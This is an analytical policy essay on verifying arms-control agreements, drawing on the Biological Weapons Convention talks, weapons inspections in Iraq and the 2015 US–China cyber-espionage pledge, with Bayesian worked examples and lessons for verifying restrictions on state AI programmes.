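The members have been discussing how to strengthen the Convention in a working group they set up in 2022. They agree that the review conference due in 2027 should create another group, devoted to compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026). Even a successful outcome would therefore only allow talks to continue. In February 2026 the United States wanted the new group to look only at the ban itself and the duty to destroy existing weapons, while many others wanted a wider remit. In August American delegates also raised questions about the words "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working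 Group* (2026).

By the end of that session, the members had provisionally agreed on nearly all the text about verification. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) puts the agreed share of the whole report at 93.5%, but none of it counts unless every member accepts the whole report. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a deep dispute over export controls. The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process could implode without an agreement.

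### How far a small AI project is like a secret laboratory

Some specialists now doubt that anyone can verify compliance with the Convention, because the same equipment and methods can be used for both medicine and weapons. The chips in a small AI project pose the same problem, since they can be used for both permitted and prohibited work.

Defensive work provides equally good cover for weapons work in biology and in AI. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) describes how Soviet scientists made an anthrax vaccine strain resistant to antibiotics. Their stated aim was to let patients take antibiotics and the live vaccine together. This aim is medically sensible, but the same technique could produce a weapon that antibiotics would not stop. A military unit that tests an AI attack agent on copies of foreign networks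 could similarly claim that the work is defensive.

The comparison breaks down over the number of people involved. Biopreparat had about 30,000 staff and operated for about 16 years before Pasechnik defected, which makes one important defector in 480,000 person-years of work. Twenty people running an AI project for the same 16 years would put in only 320. If they defected at the same rate, the chance of at least one defector would be:

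1 − (1 − 1/480,000)^320 ≈ 0.07%

This is probably too low, since most Biopreparat employees knew little about the programme's purpose and could not travel abroad. If only one in a hundred knew enough to expose it, the rate among informed people was a hundred times higher, and the chance for the AI team rises to about 6%. Legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers might raise it further. Still, a government could reasonably expect twenty carefully chosen people to keep quiet.

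Pathogens also leave much better evidence than software does. Making a biological weapon requires a laboratory, where living material can infect the staff or escape through a faulty filter. Sahl and colleagues recovered almost all of the genome of the Sverdlovsk anthrax from the tissue of two victims, 37 years after they died. They found no sign of genetic engineering, which narrowed down what had been released. An AI system can fail in testing without making anyone ill, and the victim of an attack over the internet may have logs but no copy of the system.

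This difference matters less when the AI system designs germs, because somebody still has to make and test them, as with chemical weapons. In August 2026 the chair of the working group pointed to reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not found in nature. Lewis notes that those viruses infect only bacteria. A weapons project that grew germs it had designed with AI would run the same risks of accident and exposure as any other secret laboratory.

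A defector from an AI project could be more useful than Pasechnik in one respect. Pasechnik could only describe his work, whereas an engineer might carry out the whole model on a small drive, and another government could run it to see what it does. That would be excellent evidence that the system existed, but it would not show who had built it or what they planned to do with it. The government would still have to decide how far to trust the informant, a judgement that went badly wrong over Iraq.

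## Weapons inspections in Iraq and the intelligence failure of 2003

In April 1991, after an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Sanctions, including a ban on selling oil, would stay in place until it did. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find the chemical and biological weapons and the missiles, and to make sure they were destroyed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took on the nuclear work.

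UNSCOM's powers went far beyond those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a government keep inspectors out of a site for days. UNSCOM's teams could enter any place in Iraq without notice, send samples abroad, copy records, question staff and photograph the country from the air.

### What the first inspectors missed

Iraq declared most of its chemical weapons. Between 1991 and 1994, inspectors watched it destroy 22,000 filled munitions and 690 tons of chemical agents, according to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), a history by UNSCOM's successor. But Iraq denied having a biological weapons programme, although it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam, a desert plant it had built in secret in 1988. It told inspectors the plant was meant for products such as vaccines and animal feed.

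The inspectors who first visited Al Hakam in September 1991 were suspicious because the plant had air defences and bunkers, and its buildings stood unusually far apart. But the one laboratory that tested their samples found no warfare agents, and the plant lacked the safety equipment that Western specialists considered essential for work with deadly germs. The inspectors assumed that nobody could be making such germs there without that equipment, but Iraq's scientists had accepted some risk of infection and made them anyway.

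Inspectors did not correct the mistake during brief visits in 1992 and 1993. They also visited a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant from 1991 to 1995 and judged it legitimate, although Iraq had made botulinum toxin there in 1990. Foreign governments gave UNSCOM the names of suspected biological sites, but the sites it inspected on these tips did not include Al Hakam or the vaccine plant, and none turned out to belong to the programme.

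### Growth medium and a defector

Purchase records finally exposed the programme. Iraq had bought *growth medium*, a nutrient mixture for growing bacteria, from abroad. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), UNSCOM tried in autumn 1994 to compare the amount Iraq had acquired with the amount it could have used legitimately. Iraq said the medium was for hospital tests, but its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995) put the amount in question at 17 tonnes. In April 1995, UNSCOM told the Security Council there was a high risk that Iraq had used such supplies to make biological weapons. On 1 July, Iraq admitted producing warfare agents but denied putting them into weapons.

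On 7 August, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The government blamed him for hiding information and invited UNSCOM's chairman back to Baghdad. On 17 August it admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, and three days later UNSCOM collected a large cache of documents from a chicken farm. UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995) gives this sequence, which shows that Kamel deserves only part of the credit, because the inspectors had used sales records to force the first admission five weeks before he left.

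Kamel also told UNSCOM that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons in 1991, which was essentially true. But the inspectors could not confirm it, and in 2002 American officials cited his defection as proof of how much Iraq could hide.

### Balances that nobody could close

UNSCOM checked each type of weapon with a calculation called a *material balance*:

weapons remaining = weapons made or imported − weapons used − weapons destroyed

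This worked well for imported missiles. The foreign supplier gave UNSCOM delivery figures and engine serial numbers, and inspectors dug up the remains of missiles that Iraq said it had blown up. By November 1997 they had accounted for 817 of the 819 missiles, according to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999).

Other balances were much worse because Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991. The Council had ordered it to destroy them under supervision, but Iraq wanted to conceal how much it had owned. It said it had destroyed many of the records too. That left it with little evidence that the weapons were gone, and some of what it said about the destruction was false. For example, it claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles when it had destroyed 83, to hide that it had been building missile engines.

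Small errors in Iraq's chemical weapons records could look like a hidden arsenal. Iraq said it had used more than 101,000 chemical munitions in combat, so a 5% error would come to about 5,000 munitions. In July 1998, inspectors found a document suggesting that Iraq had dropped about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the document away from the chief inspector. The difference could have meant thousands of hidden bombs or just bad bookkeeping during a long war. UNSCOM had no reliable totals for biological weapons and could not draw up a balance for them.

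Iraq had lied about some of the gaps in its declarations, though not to hide weapons it still had. A former worker in the biological programme told the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, that 550 kilograms of growth medium Iraq had declared "lost" had been used to make undeclared anthrax before the 1991 war. The inspectors had been right to distrust Iraq's explanation, but UNMOVIC later concluded that Iraq had apparently destroyed all its bulk biological agents in 1991.

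In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either prove it still had banned weapons or declare that it had disarmed. UNSCOM refused, since Iraq controlled the information and the Security Council had made Iraq responsible for full disclosure. A government could pass Iraq's test by hiding evidence well, but one that had destroyed its records might never pass UNSCOM's.

The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. Early in 1999, newspapers reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's work as cover for eavesdropping on Iraq's leaders. UNMOVIC lists fear of such spying among Iraq's likely reasons for concealment, though a government with no banned weapons would have had the same fear.

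### Four months of inspections

The Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. Iraq admitted its inspectors only when the United States threatened war. From 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which had not been inspected before. The IAEA carried out another 237 at 148 sites. These figures are from the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003).

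UNMOVIC's report to the Council (2003) says that its teams arrived without notice, nearly always got in promptly, and saw no convincing evidence that Iraq had known they were coming. They found a missile that exceeded the permitted range, the Al Samoud 2, and oversaw the destruction of at least 50. They also found 231 illegal missile engines, 14 empty rocket warheads suitable for chemical weapons, and a litre or less of an ingredient for mustard gas. Iraq dug up the remains of 104 of the 157 biological bombs that it said it had destroyed in 1991. UNSCOM had earlier verified 24 at the same place, which left 29 unaccounted for.

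Interviews were less successful. UNMOVIC asked for private interviews with 54 scientists and got 14. Scientists who had helped destroy anthrax in 1991 might have settled one of the most important questions, but the inspectors had to leave before interviewing them.

Blix (2003), in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, reported that apart from the missile, inspectors had found no significant quantities of banned items and no evidence that Iraq had resumed its programmes. But he said the long list of unaccounted-for items was no shorter than before, and again warned the Council not to assume that these items existed. An American-led invasion had begun in March, a day after the inspectors left.

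### The claims of 2002 and the search afterwards

The American and British governments had expressed far more confidence than Blix. The CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, published in 2002, said that Iraq had restarted production of chemical weapons. It also said that Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most American analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for bombs, though the paper acknowledged that some disagreed. The *British dossier on Iraq* said that Iraq had mobile laboratories and could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order.

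After the invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, to find the weapons. The team had more access than any earlier inspectors because the old government was gone and many of its officials were in custody. In October 2004 its leader, Charles Duelfer, told the US Senate that Iraq had no chemical or biological weapons when the war began, though he could not rule out a few leftovers, and that it had not been trying to restart its nuclear programme, according to RFE/RL. American troops found about 5,000 chemical munitions over the following years, but these dated from before 1991 and many were corroded.

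| Claim | Main evidence at the time | What investigators concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme | Aluminium tubes | It had not, and the tubes were probably for artillery rockets |
| Mobile laboratories were making germs | An informant, "Curveball" | The informant had invented them |
| Iraq had up to 500 tonnes of chemical agents | Satellite pictures of trucks at depots | It had no substantial stocks |
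| Some weapons were ready within 45 minutes | A second-hand report from inside Iraq | There were no such weapons to use |

"Curveball" was an Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence officers interviewed him and passed reports to Washington, but no American intelligence officer questioned him about his claims before the war. Analysts took the detail and technical plausibility of his account as a sign that it was true.

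Even accurate intelligence misled analysts. American agencies had intercepted messages in which Iraqi officers ordered a site cleaned before inspectors arrived, and US Secretary of State Colin Powell played recordings of Iraqi officers to the Security Council in February 2003. War on the Rocks' *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* says that, according to Iraqi records, the government feared inspectors would find residue from a programme that had ended long before. A government hiding weapons would have given the same order, so the messages did little to show whether Iraq still had weapons.

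### Why the agencies were wrong

A British review led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported in July 2004. It faulted the intelligence services for relying too heavily on questionable human sources, some of them dissidents, according to summaries by the Acronym Institute and the Arms Control Association. Butler found no deliberate distortion by politicians. But he said the government's dossier had left out important warnings about how thin the intelligence was and should not have included the 45-minute claim in the form it did (RFE/RL, 2004).

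The Silberman-Robb Commission (2005), which President Bush appointed, found that American agencies had been "dead wrong" in nearly everything they concluded about Iraq's weapons before the war. It criticised the agencies for collecting little good information, analysing it badly and failing to say how much of their case was assumption. For example, analysts thought activity at suspected chemical sites had increased, when part of the apparent increase came from satellites photographing those sites more often.

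The commission also found that analysts had counted poor sources as confirmation of one another. According to its report, Powell's speech included claims about mobile laboratories from a second informant, whom American military intelligence had already labelled a fabricator. Counting one source several times can greatly inflate an analyst's confidence. Suppose that an informant's story is three times as likely to reach an agency if a weapons programme exists as if it does not. Hearing the story should raise a 50% probability that the programme exists to 75%. If four agencies each receive the story from the same informant and an analyst treats them as four independent sources, the likelihood ratio becomes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, and the probability rises from 50% to almost 99%.

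Silberman and Robb found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, but their commission had no mandate to examine how policymakers used the intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that without a full account, nobody could tell whether the agencies needed more pushing or had been pushed too hard.

The political scientist Robert Jervis put more weight on psychology. According to a Shepherd Express review of his 2010 book *Why Intelligence Fails*, he argued that people's expectations and needs strongly influenced what they saw in the evidence. Jervis thought that analysts using better methods would still have concluded that Iraq probably had weapons, but would have been much less sure. Saddam had used gas, hidden a germ programme for four years and obstructed inspectors, so it seemed far-fetched that he had disarmed but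 would not prove it.

This explanation of the analysts' mistake is convincing, partly because French and German intelligence also suspected that Iraq had some banned weapons, although their governments opposed the war. But it does not explain the invasion. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* points out that the public campaign for war began before American agencies wrote their main estimate, and that Bush did not read the whole estimate at the time.

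### Why Iraq could not clear itself

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) explains why Iraq, if it had nothing to hide after 1991, did not simply prove this and get the sanctions lifted. If Iraq's leaders kept denying what they had done, the sanctions would stay. But each new admission showed that the previous declaration had been false, which also made it less likely that the sanctions would end.

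Iraq's leaders also had trouble controlling their own officials. Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995, but officials kept acting as if they had something to hide, according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*. For years they had risked severe punishment for telling inspectors too much, and the new order did not make them feel safe speaking openly. Foreign analysts tended to assume that everything Iraqi officials did followed a single plan from the top.

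*Sanctions with Inspectors* puts more of the blame on Washington, arguing that the main obstacle to full disclosure was the difficulty of convincing Baghdad that the sanctions could ever end. Iraq had good reason to doubt this. In 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said that her government did not agree that sanctions should be lifted if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In June 1998 UNSCOM gave Iraq a list of priority issues and noted that settling all of them would still not amount to a full accounting.

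Another explanation is that Saddam was bluffing, leaving some doubt about his weapons to frighten Iran and other enemies. *Why Leaders Lie* summarises this view, which appears in the Iraq Survey Group's report. He may well have seen some benefit in the doubt, but Iraq's government kept telling the world that it had no banned weapons, which would have been a strange way to bluff. Braut-Hegghammer's account also better explains the confused behaviour of Iraqi officials.

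South Africa shows that a government can clear itself of suspicion. In 1993 it announced that it had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them in secret. It had destroyed many documents, but it had kept the operating records of its uranium plants, and it let IAEA inspectors visit any site they wanted. The IAEA could check the uranium balance and found nothing to suggest that the declaration was incomplete. South Africa's leaders also wanted to rejoin the world economy and had good reason to believe honesty would help.

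### How much an empty inspection should count

By early 2003 the inspectors had visited hundreds of sites and found no weapons stockpiles. Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, roughly shows how much this should have changed opinions.

Suppose that the odds were 9 to 1 that Iraq had a weapons programme, a 90% chance, and that one round of inspections had a 30% chance of missing it. If there was no programme, the inspectors would certainly find none. The likelihood ratio of an empty round is therefore 0.3, and the odds change as follows:

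after one empty round: 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 to 1, or 73%

after a second, independent round: 2.7 × 0.3 = 0.81 to 1, or 45%

Someone who began almost certain that Iraq had a programme would have thought it slightly more likely than not that Iraq had none after two rounds of inspections that found nothing. This assumes that a programme that escaped the first round was no more likely than any other to escape the second.

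To see what happens otherwise, imagine 1,000 governments in Iraq's position, 900 of which have a programme. Suppose that 225 of the programmes are in places that this kind of inspection never covers, and that each round has a 1 in 15 chance of missing each of the other 675. The first round misses 225 + 45 = 270 programmes, or 30% of the 900, as before. The second round finds 42 of the 45 that the first missed by chance and none of the 225. That leaves 228 programmes among 328 governments with clean reports, so the chance that any given one of these governments has a programme is still 70%.

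| Empty rounds | Independent rounds | Same concealment defeats each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 45% | 70% |
| 3 | 20% | 69% |

In the last column, further rounds of the same kind can never bring the figure below 69%. UNSCOM's early visits to Al Hakam had this problem because the inspectors kept relying on the same wrong belief about safety equipment, so another visit by people with that belief added very little evidence. The growth-medium figures were far stronger evidence because Iraq could clean a factory but could not alter foreign companies' sales records.

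The inspections of 2002 and 2003 fell between the two columns. A programme hidden in an unknown building could have escaped all 731 visits, so they were not 731 independent tests. But the inspectors used several methods and could test particular claims. The IAEA examined the aluminium tubes and concluded before the war that they were probably for rockets. Blix said in June 2003 that his teams had found something at only three of the sites that intelligence agencies had suggested, and no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. Those visits should have reduced confidence in the agencies' sources as well as in the existence of weapons at those sites. The US government instead treated the lack of weapons there as further evidence that Iraq was good at hiding them.

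Anyone who suspects concealment needs to check whether any inspection result could change their mind. If they would treat finding weapons as proof of guilt and finding none as proof of skilful concealment, the inspections have no value as evidence.

### The case that inspections worked

Defenders of the inspectors reply that inspection succeeded in Iraq but governments refused to believe the findings. Iraq had no significant arsenal by 2003. UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq had resumed its chemical or biological programmes after 1991. It says that after the early 1990s Iraq worked on banned missiles only while the inspectors were away, from 1999 to 2002, and the inspectors found the resulting missile within weeks of their return.

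The record mostly supports this view, with some qualifications. Blix acknowledged that Iraq had declared almost all the weapons it destroyed under UN supervision, and Iraq destroyed many of the rest by itself. Inspections deserve some indirect credit for that, since fear of discovery was one reason to get rid of the weapons. Sanctions also made it harder to rebuild. The inspectors did not tell the Council in March 2003 that Iraq had disarmed. Blix said the remaining work would take months, which the United States and Britain were not willing to allow.

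Few governments would accept the conditions that made these results possible. Iraq had lost a war, foreign aircraft patrolled much of its airspace, and the Council controlled its oil income. Even so, UNSCOM needed four years to get Iraq to admit to a biological weapons programme with several production sites. Inspectors under an AI agreement between major powers would have far less access, and they might be looking for something small enough to fit in one room.

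### Gaps in the records of an AI programme

A verifier of AI restrictions would soon face gaps like those in Iraq's records. Large numbers of AI chips already have no publicly known owner. Suppose a government cannot account for 5% of its chips. Suppose also that 90% of cheating governments would have such a gap, as would 60% of compliant ones, because companies resell chips, scrap them and keep poor records. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the gap should raise a 20% estimated probability of cheating only to about 27%. That would justify asking more questions but not announcing a violation.

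A government accused of keeping a forbidden AI system would find it even harder than Iraq did to prove that it had destroyed the system. Six years after Iraq blew up missile engines, UNSCOM could still dig them up and match them to a supplier's list, but a deleted AI model leaves no such remains. A government that wanted to give up a forbidden system would therefore need to invite witnesses before deleting it and keep the records of who had built it, where it had run and who had received copies. Inspectors could compare these records with the accounts of staff and suppliers, though the records would not rule out a hidden copy.

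An agreement could also encourage governments to admit past violations by letting them do so without penalty for a fixed period, and by stating in advance what evidence would settle each type of accusation. Some governments would abuse this by confessing to an old system to protect a new one, as Iraq did in July 1995 when it admitted making biological agents but not filling bombs with them. But without such terms, a government that had stopped cheating would have little reason to admit its past violations.

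## The 2015 US–China agreement on commercial cyber espionage

In September 2015, the United States and China agreed not to hack into computers to steal companies' secrets for the benefit of their own companies. The agreement is a close precedent for a use restriction on AI because it ruled out one purpose for hacking while letting both governments keep all their hacking tools. They could still spy on each other for reasons of state. The agreement provided for no inspectors, whereas inspectors in Iraq could look for factories and missiles.

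### The pledge and the pressure behind it

Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced the agreement, which was not a treaty, in Washington on 25 September. Obama called it a "common understanding", according to the transcript in Public Papers of the Presidents (2015). Each promised that his government would not use hacking to steal intellectual property, including trade secrets and other confidential business information, or "knowingly support" others who did. The White House's fact sheet, quoted in Conventus Law (2015), limits the promise to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

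This wording had large loopholes. An air force could steal a jet engine design to improve its own fighters, but not to help an airliner manufacturer. A government that avoided asking what its contractors were doing could say it had not knowingly supported them. The pledge did not cover theft of government data. That summer, the US government had disclosed that hackers had taken the personal records of about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. American officials suspected China, but they regarded the theft as ordinary spying, which they wanted to remain free to do themselves.

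Rennack and Theohary's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* lists the other main parts of the deal: timely answers to requests for help against malicious cyber activity, joint work on international norms, and a high-level dialogue. Officials would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had answered such requests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Each government had to find violations by itself.

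China made the promise under pressure. In February 2013, the American security company Mandiant reported that a Chinese army unit had been stealing from companies for years. In May 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with commercial cyber espionage, the first such charges against a foreign government's personnel. In April 2015, Obama authorised sanctions on foreign hackers and those who benefit from their hacking. By September, newspapers reported that his administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese individuals and companies. Nine days before the agreement was announced, Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop".

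### What FireEye counted

The best public figures on compliance come from FireEye, a company that sells protection against hackers. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese interests. FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant, drew on its investigations of hacked companies, the networks it monitored for clients and data from its security products. It counted only successful remote entries into a victim's network, and found 262 between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States.

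The monthly number of active intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). A Reuters story carried by Fortune, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), reported that China appeared to be keeping its promise. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye concluded that the agreement was only one point in a series of changes that had been going on for years.

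FireEye saw only some of the intrusions, and which ones it saw depended on who its customers were. The blog emptywheel (2016) pointed out that the latest figures might rise, because companies often call in investigators months or years after a break-in. This objection is sound, but it can't explain most of the fall. Even if two-thirds of the intrusions active in May 2016 were still undiscovered, the true number would have been under 15, almost 80% lower than in April 2014.

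Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the announcement. In June 2016 a senior US official said the government was not ready to declare that China was fully complying, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*.

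### The accusations of 2018

In March 2018 the US Trade Representative, the government's chief trade negotiator, accused China of violating the agreement. The Trump administration used the report containing this accusation to justify tariffs on Chinese goods, so the office had a reason to find violations. But in July, almost three years after the pledge, the State Department would say only that it was "monitoring" China's commitment (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*).

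In October 2018, American prosecutors charged two Chinese intelligence officers and eight other people over the theft of jet engine designs. The prosecutors said a Chinese state-owned company was developing a similar engine for airliners, which suggests a commercial purpose. But the thefts took place between 2010 and May 2015, before the pledge.

In December 2018, US prosecutors charged two men who they said had worked with China's Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. According to the charges, the men's group broke into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, which gave it access to those firms' data. Prosecutors said the group also took personal data on more than 100,000 members of the US Navy and stayed active into 2018. The Justice Department said this activity violated the 2015 pledge. China denied the accusations.

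### Compliance, concealment or reorganisation

The fall in FireEye's figures has at least three possible explanations. China may have decided to steal fewer trade secrets, its hackers may have become harder to detect, or the government may have reorganised them for reasons of its own.

Better concealment probably accounts for only part of the fall. The number of intrusions FireEye observed is the true number multiplied by the share it detected:

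observed intrusions = actual intrusions × share detected

If FireEye detected half of all intrusions in April 2014, the 70 it observed meant there were 140. If there were still 140 in May 2016, it was detecting fewer than 4% of them. For detection to fall that far, most of the hackers would have had to change their methods, but FireEye saw no coordinated change. One group that broke into chemical companies used the same tools and infrastructure from mid-2014 to June 2016. But another group replaced many of its tools after a report exposed one of them, and the attacks on computer-service companies show that some hackers found less conspicuous ways in.

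China's military reorganisation fits the timing better. Xi had been cracking down since 2012 on officials who used state resources for their own ends. These may have included army hackers who sold stolen secrets on the side. On 31 December 2015 he reorganised the armed forces and put their cyber units under a new Strategic Support Force. Those the United States charged also changed, from army officers in 2014 to people working with the civilian intelligence service in 2018.

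FireEye also reported fewer intrusions across the United States and 25 other countries combined, but it did not publish separate trends. Most of the other countries had no such agreement with China in 2014 or early 2015, so a similar fall in each of them would point towards reorganisation, while a much steeper fall in the United States would point towards American pressure.

American pressure also fits the timing, since prosecutors charged the five officers just before the decline began. Most likely, pressure and reorganisation together reduced the theft, and the pledge itself added little. China had good reason to expect a penalty in 2015, unlike Iraq, which expected none and so kept using gas in the 1980s even after its attacks were repeatedly exposed.

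### The intruder, the state and the purpose

To show that China had broken its promise, an accuser had to establish who broke into a network, whether the Chinese government was responsible, and whether the purpose was commercial. Each conclusion depends on the one before. If investigators are 90% sure of the group, 80% sure that a government directed it and 50% sure that the purpose was commercial, their confidence in a violation is only:

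0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36%

Identifying the group was the easiest of these. Investigators compare the language settings in malicious software and the intruders' working hours, servers and tools. An intruder could fake any one of these clues, but faking all of them for years without a mistake is hard. FireEye says it never finds a "smoking gun" and relies on accumulating evidence.

Showing that the state was responsible is harder. FireEye's 72 groups included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and the company doubted that the government directed them all to the same extent. An analyst interviewed in The Cipher Brief's *Chinese Cyber Spies Target Asian Neighbors* said that governments often use contractors for such work, which makes the governments' role very hard to find.

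The purpose of a theft was the hardest thing to establish, because the same stolen file can be useful to an army and a company. In one case, hackers inside an American technology company collected data on navigation software, which could guide either a missile or a delivery van. Hackers also entered the networks of four makers of semiconductors or semiconductor chemicals, but FireEye did not see them take any data. FireEye says it is difficult to classify such spying without knowing what the thief does with the data. That information is inside the country that stole the data, and the agreement gave no one access to it.

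Sometimes the choice of target reveals the purpose. According to the 2014 charges, the army officers took cost figures and confidential legal correspondence from SolarWorld, a solar panel maker that was fighting a trade case against Chinese competitors, and it is hard to think of a military use for either. In 2017, prosecutors charged three people from a Chinese security firm, Boyusec, with crimes that included stealing a company's plans for more accurate positioning on mobile phones. That theft came after the pledge and looked commercial, but the prosecutors did not allege that the state was behind it.

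| Charges | State's role, as alleged | Evidence of commercial purpose | After the pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army officers, May 2014 | Serving officers | Strong, a solar firm's costs and legal papers | No |
| Boyusec, November 2017 | None alleged | Fairly strong, phone technology | Partly |
| Jet engines, October 2018 | Intelligence officers | Fairly strong, a similar airliner engine | No |
| Computer-service companies, December 2018 | Work with an intelligence service | Mixed, business and Navy data | Partly |

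The last case comes closest to a violation, but the men faced charges of hacking, fraud and identity theft, none of which required prosecutors to prove that a Chinese company was meant to benefit. They have not stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence.

One Chinese intelligence officer, Xu Yanjun, was tried in the United States after Belgium arrested him in April 2018 and extradited him. A jury convicted him in 2021 of trying to steal aviation companies' secrets. He mostly worked by recruiting the companies' employees. Investigators recovered his messages and notes from backups of his phone, a kind of evidence they rarely get from hackers who stay in their own country.

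### Why many specialists doubt that cyber arms control can work

Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, ask why governments have no arms control for cyberspace when misunderstandings there could start a war. One difficulty is deciding what to control. The European Leadership Network's *Cyber arms control* (2020) notes that people disagree about what "cyber" means. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* cites work arguing that many cyber weapons may not be weapons until someone uses them in a particular way.

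Inspection would also make many hacking tools useless, whereas an inspector can count missiles without damaging them. These tools exploit a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. An inspector who saw the code could copy the tool or tell the maker about the flaw, and the tool would stop working on any machine that got the repair. A government that agreed to destroy a tool could also keep a copy or write it again.

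The history of EternalBlue, a tool built by the US National Security Agency, shows both problems. In March 2017, Microsoft fixed the flaw that the tool exploited. A month later, an unidentified group published the tool online. The United States still had its own copy but could no longer control who else used it. In May, North Korean hackers used the tool in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals. In June, Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine to companies around the world.

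A paper from INSS, an Israeli research institute, concludes that if arms control needs dependable verification, cyber warfare is "a terrible candidate". Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach* reports that specialists interviewed by the researcher Helene Pleil and her colleagues saw no chance of verification because it would have to be so intrusive. Pleil therefore recommends banning certain actions rather than the tools.

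A ban on actions is easiest to check if it is defined by the target and the damage. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the victims knew within minutes. A rule against cutting off civilians' power would forbid such an attack whether its purpose was military or commercial, so investigators would not have to determine the purpose. They would still have to identify the attackers, which can take much longer. The British and American governments publicly blamed Russia for the NotPetya cyberattack in February 2018, almost eight months after it happened. American prosecutors did not charge Russian officers over the Ukrainian power cut until October 2020.

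Such a rule doesn't settle cases where hackers have broken in but not yet done any damage. In 2024, the US government said that Chinese hackers had entered the networks of American power, water and transport companies to prepare for sabotage in a future conflict. China denied it. A hacker who is inside a power company's network but has not damaged it might be spying or preparing an attack, so judging the intrusion again depends on knowing its purpose.

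### The UN norms, and military AI

The United Nations already has rules of this kind. In July 2015, two months before the US–China pledge, a group of government experts proposed 11 norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. All UN members later endorsed them, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms*. Under one norm, states should not "conduct or knowingly support" activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure in breach of international law. Under others, they should answer requests for help from states under attack and consider all relevant information before blaming anyone.

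A victim can cite the agreed norms in an accusation, but they are voluntary and no UN body investigates violations. The *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* reaffirmed them in July 2025 but added little, according to WiredGov's *UN Norms* (2026). Governments have since created a permanent forum to continue the talks. They also disagree about the law behind the norms, and only 37 states, fewer than one in five UN members, have published their positions on it, according to Khotcholava's *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (2026).

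*From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, examines what lessons future talks on military AI could take from the cyber norms, including on accountability and building confidence between states. Governments held their first informal UN exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) predicts that further progress will be difficult because the great powers are reluctant to negotiate joint norms, although the United States and China made pledges to each other about AI that year.

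The infrastructure norm would apply unchanged to an AI-run attack. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers, the victim would not have to search its logs for signs of AI involvement, because the norm covers the damage whatever caused it. A rule specifically against autonomous cyberattacks would require that extra proof, so it would be worthwhile only if governments wanted to forbid something the existing norm allows, such as letting an AI system choose and attack military networks without human approval.

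## Cyber operations run by AI: what the evidence shows

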